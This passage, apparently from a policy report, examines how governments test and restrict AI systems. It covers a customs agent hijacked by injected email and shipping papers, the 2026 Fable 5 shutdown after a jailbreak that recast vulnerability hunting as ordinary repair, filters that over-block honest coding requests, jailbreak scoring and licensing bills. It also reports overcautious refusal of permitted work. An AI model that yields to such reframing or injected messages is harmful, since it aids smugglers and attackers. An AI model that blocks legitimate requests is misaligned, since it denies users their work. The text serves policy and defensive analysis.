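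Neither announcement gives CAISI a veto over purchases. That is reasonable, because CAISI's staff don't know how much harm a missed crate of rifles would do to a port. But an agency in a hurry can still buy a product that did badly in testing. GSA presents the partnership as a way to adopt AI faster, so few people in it have a reason to push to reject a product.

The Pentagon's testing-oversight office can report that a weapon did badly in its trials, but other officials decide whether troops get it. The Pentagon can also act against a supplier for reasons unrelated to testing. Early in 2026, in a dispute over contract terms, it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which in effect barred the military and some contractors from using the company's models. In March a federal judge, Rita Lin, rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a saboteur for disagreeing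 with it, as Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* recounts. The case was still in court in the summer.

In Britain, the department that buys a system decides whether to use it. UK AISI can warn a developer or publish a finding, but it cannot order anyone to delay a launch.

### What the customs directors decide

The trial with 40 officers gives the directors a way to judge whether the unrepaired agent is better than none. Officers who saw the agent's flags opened 85% of the prohibited shipments it had flagged and 20% of those it had missed. If attackers hijack the agent on a share x of the shipments it would otherwise flag, the officers will open

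0.9 × [85% × (1 − x) + 20% × x] + 0.1 × 20%

of all prohibited shipments. With no attackers, that is about 79%. If every smuggler attacked as persistently as the security firm did, x would be 9 out of 40, or 22.5%, and the officers would open about 65%. That still beats the 59% they open on their own. But the firm tested only 40 shipments, and at the top of the 95% interval, where x is 38%, the figure falls to 56%. The agent stops being worth having when attackers succeed on more than a third of shipments, and the test does not rule that out.

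Averages also make the agent look safer here than it is. The smugglers who bother to attack it will tend to be organised and carrying dangerous cargo, and a message that works once can be reused or sold.

The directors therefore put the agent into service at the larger port with two limits, instead of simply buying or refusing it. The agent reads shipping papers but not email, and it can request an inspection but cannot cancel one that an officer or the old list of rules has ordered. Seven of the nine successful attacks came by email and two by shipping papers, but the firm can't assume that the first limit will cut the attackers' success rate from 22.5% to 5%. The attackers had 100 messages per shipment and used most of them on email because it worked. Attackers confined to papers would put all their effort into papers, so the firm has to run the exercise again under the new rules. It also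 has to repeat the ordinary accuracy test, since an agent without email has less information.

Meanwhile the vendor works on the repair. Suppose the firm then writes new attacks, and they fail on all 40 shipments. The true success rate could still be about 7%. The directors accept that risk for email from registered importers but keep blocking email from everyone else. They also name the official who can switch the agent off, and they keep the old rules in working order as a fallback. The port may need the fallback for reasons unrelated to smuggling, because the company that makes the underlying model can lose the right to supply it in a single evening.

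### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend software. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak.

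Researchers at Amazon found a narrower way around Fable's refusals. According to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their paper, Fable refused to examine faulty code for security weaknesses but went ahead when the researchers described the job as ordinary repair work (Fortune, 2026). The researchers then turned its output into working scripts by hand. In this way Fable identified several flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

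Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. On Friday 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline, Fortune reported. A letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

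The government's case comes mostly from David Sacks, who posted his account the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," New Kerala (2026) quoted him as saying. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks also said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. He argued that because Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, a jailbreak that let people operate it had to be serious.

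The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and turned to export controls only when that failed. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that the government had given no sign that it saw a threat to national security before it issued the ultimatum. Both accounts may be roughly true if officials spent hours on the phone asking for a voluntary withdrawal and Anthropic did not expect an export order to follow.

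Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave users no new capabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. More than 100 security leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. Anthropic added that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models because of them would stop nearly all new releases.

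### Was the jailbreak serious?

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the particular flaws in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Amazon's examples were easy. Weaker and stronger models can both succeed on easy examples, which doesn't show what the stronger one could do on harder ones. Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, and Sacks worried that a gap in Fable's safeguards might give access to Mythos's abilities.

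Testers could settle this by giving much harder hacking tasks to the jailbroken Fable, Mythos, and an older model such as Opus 4.8. If the jailbroken Fable scored about as well as Opus 4.8, Anthropic would be right that the technique opened up only routine work. If it scored close to Mythos, Sacks would be right. Anthropic states that the technique opened up just one kind of borderline behaviour, but neither side has published results from such a test. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so readers have only Anthropic's paraphrase.

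The tester's interests deserve as much attention as the finding. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud service, but also develops competing models. A shutdown could hurt its investment and cloud sales while helping its own models, so its interests do not clearly favor either outcome, and nobody has shown that it acted in bad faith. But Fortune could not establish why Amazon had tested Fable's safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. Testers usually tell the vendor privately and agree on a time for the repair, as CAISI did with OpenAI, which fixed its ChatGPT Agent within one business day. In this case, Amazon's report reached a cabinet secretary through a chief executive, and the order followed at once.

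CAISI could have checked the technique first, but the independent check came only after the penalty. The centre already had an agreement with Anthropic and staff who knew how to attack safeguards, and the technique was simple enough that they could probably have reproduced it in a day or two. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes reversing this order, so that CAISI reviews the model and Commerce's export office restricts it only on a written CAISI finding. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can trigger a ban. The risk is real, and outside testers may hold back too, because they now know that a report about one weakness can take a product away from its users worldwide.

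### A poor tool for the job

The government never published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that might help develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce often uses such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It had never before used one to cut off every foreigner from a product that had been free of export controls.

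A user's nationality has little to do with the danger they pose. Read literally, the letter let an American criminal keep using Fable but shut out British hospitals and the staff of UK AISI, who had helped to test the model a few weeks earlier. At a G7 meeting that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that if America could cut off access from one day to the next, it would hurt its own AI companies as well as their customers. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* quotes him and points out that access to Chinese open-weight models can't be cut off in this way. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This makes such models attractive to a foreign ministry choosing a supplier, but it is also the main problem with them for anyone worried about misuse.

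Commerce eased the order on 26 June by letting a set of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned to users everywhere on 1 July. In the letter that ended the episode, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the next company in the same position has nothing to guide it.

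### What the repair cost

Anthropic's fix was a new classifier that filters requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and when it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. That figure covers only one technique, which is now widely known, and CAISI's hijacking tests showed that such figures poorly predict resistance to new attacks.

The new classifier also blocks more honest programmers. Anthropic had already set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, a "safety margin" wider than in any of its earlier launches, and users had complained. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* treats the extra refusals as the main drawback of the deal. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for them. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million coding requests are malicious.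 A filter that catches 99 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of honest requests will stop about 10,000 honest requests. Widening the margin until the filter wrongly blocks 2% would stop another 10,000 honest requests and catch at most one more malicious one.

Some of those honest requests come from people repairing insecure software, so blocking them reduces safety as well as inconveniencing users. Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 lessens the harm, but it also makes the fix slightly odd, because Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. The filter is worth having only if the jailbroken Fable would have gone further than the older model, which is disputed.

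The redirection creates a testing problem for buyers. If the customs vendor had built its agent on Fable 5, a false alarm in the filter would occasionally send a shipment to a different model from the one the agency tested. The security firm would have to record which model handled each case and check how well the agent performs on the redirected ones. The agency's lawyers would also have questions, because Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help it detect jailbreaks, and the customs data include the names of importers under suspicion.

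### Scoring a jailbreak

Sacks and Amodei could both call themselves reasonable because there was no agreed scale for how bad the jailbreak was. Ordinary software security has had one since 2005, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The table applies the draft's four proposed criteria to Amazon's finding and to the customs agent as it was before the repair. The criteria fit the customs agent less closely because its weakness is a hijacking rather than a jailbreak.

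| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding | Customs agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets far more than existing tools offer | Low for the flaws in the report, disputed beyond them | High: rifles leave the port unopened |
| Breadth | One technique works for many different attacks | One kind of task, according to Anthropic | Narrow: it only hides or exposes shipments |
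| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | Easy to prompt, but people had to build the scripts | Mixed: one of nine worked on the first message |
| Discoverability | Others already know it or can easily find it | Low at first, high once the press had described it | Low, unless a smuggler can practise on the same model |

With a shared scale, officials and Anthropic would at least have known in June that they disagreed about the first row, and could have run tests to settle it. Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the partners also want a standard definition of a universal jailbreak, a term that much of Anthropic's defence relied on.

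The draft lists criteria without specifying how to weigh them or which score should lead a government to act, and the companies whose products it would rate are writing it. Discoverability can change overnight, as it did when the shutdown made Amazon's technique famous. Capability gain compares a jailbroken model with whatever else people can get, and that baseline rises with every release. If each jailbroken model helps criminals slightly more than the last, every jailbreak will score low while the help available to them keeps growing. Testers could correct for this by also comparing each jailbreak with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026.

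Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banks. That is a very high threshold for promising an immediate response, and a government will probably want a lower one.

### Is this a licensing system?

The executive order of 2 June ruled out a compulsory licence for new models, and Commerce withdrew Fable ten days later. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. Adam Conner argued in an October article for Lawfare, and in more detail in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that these steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. His reason was that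 after June every developer had to assume it might lose its product if it refused a request.

People with quite different politics agree that US controls on AI models can amount to licensing. When Trump signed the order, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted that the voluntary scheme would turn into involuntary preapproval. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein told Understanding AI that the order against Anthropic was legally plausible and that export controls "really can create a de facto licensing regime". Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) argues that the delay to GPT-5.6 showed the government had not merely singled out Anthropic.

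The case against the label is that OpenAI agreed to a request it had no legal obligation to accept. According to Stratfor, the company also said clearly that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. Two releases in one month are weak evidence of a system. A developer that declined a request and launched anyway would settle the matter, but no such case is on record.

A licensing system would at least have published rules, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal, none of which developers had in June.

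### Who should be able to block a model

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out how. Two proposals show what such a law might look like. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026, and *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains its provisions. Anthropic's own draft became public in October, when Politico reported on it. The table's information on that draft comes from CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

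| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who blocks the model | The Commerce Secretary, on a written finding | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| When a court gets involved | After the order, if the developer challenges it | Before any order |
| Danger required | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures |
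| Outside evaluators | Commerce licenses them and checks their independence from the industry | They register with Commerce, and developers may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result |

Under both proposals, an evaluator who finds an imminent danger has 72 hours to tell Commerce. The proposals differ mainly in when Commerce must justify stopping a model. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce issue the order first and justify it at a hearing afterwards. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce has to prove its case before it can stop the model.

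Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that Anthropic's draft would require the judge to weigh only the harm to the developer, not the harm to the public from leaving a dangerous model in use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But he sees a reason for a weaker shutdown power, since a president who disliked a company could abuse a strong one. He also prefers the draft's rules on evaluators' access to information, as quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

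The FRONTIER Act has the better sequence for a real emergency, because a dangerous model can cause harm while lawyers prepare for court. But its safeguards against abuse are slower than they look. A provisional order could have covered the entire Fable shutdown, which lasted less than three weeks.

Neither proposal would easily have justified that shutdown on the public evidence, since nobody has shown that Amazon's jailbreak threatened 50 lives. Anthropic's favourite argument, that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, might not have helped it much either. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) disregards information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model.

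The threshold may be too high for other cases. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi points out that the break-in at Hugging Face came nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has conceded that it is probably time to reconsider the figures. He also maintains that the draft leaves export controls in place. If he is right, a future administration could avoid the judge by sending another letter.

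Other members of Congress would give the power to different agencies. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The American AI Security Act would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the NSA before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by 30 more, and that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills.
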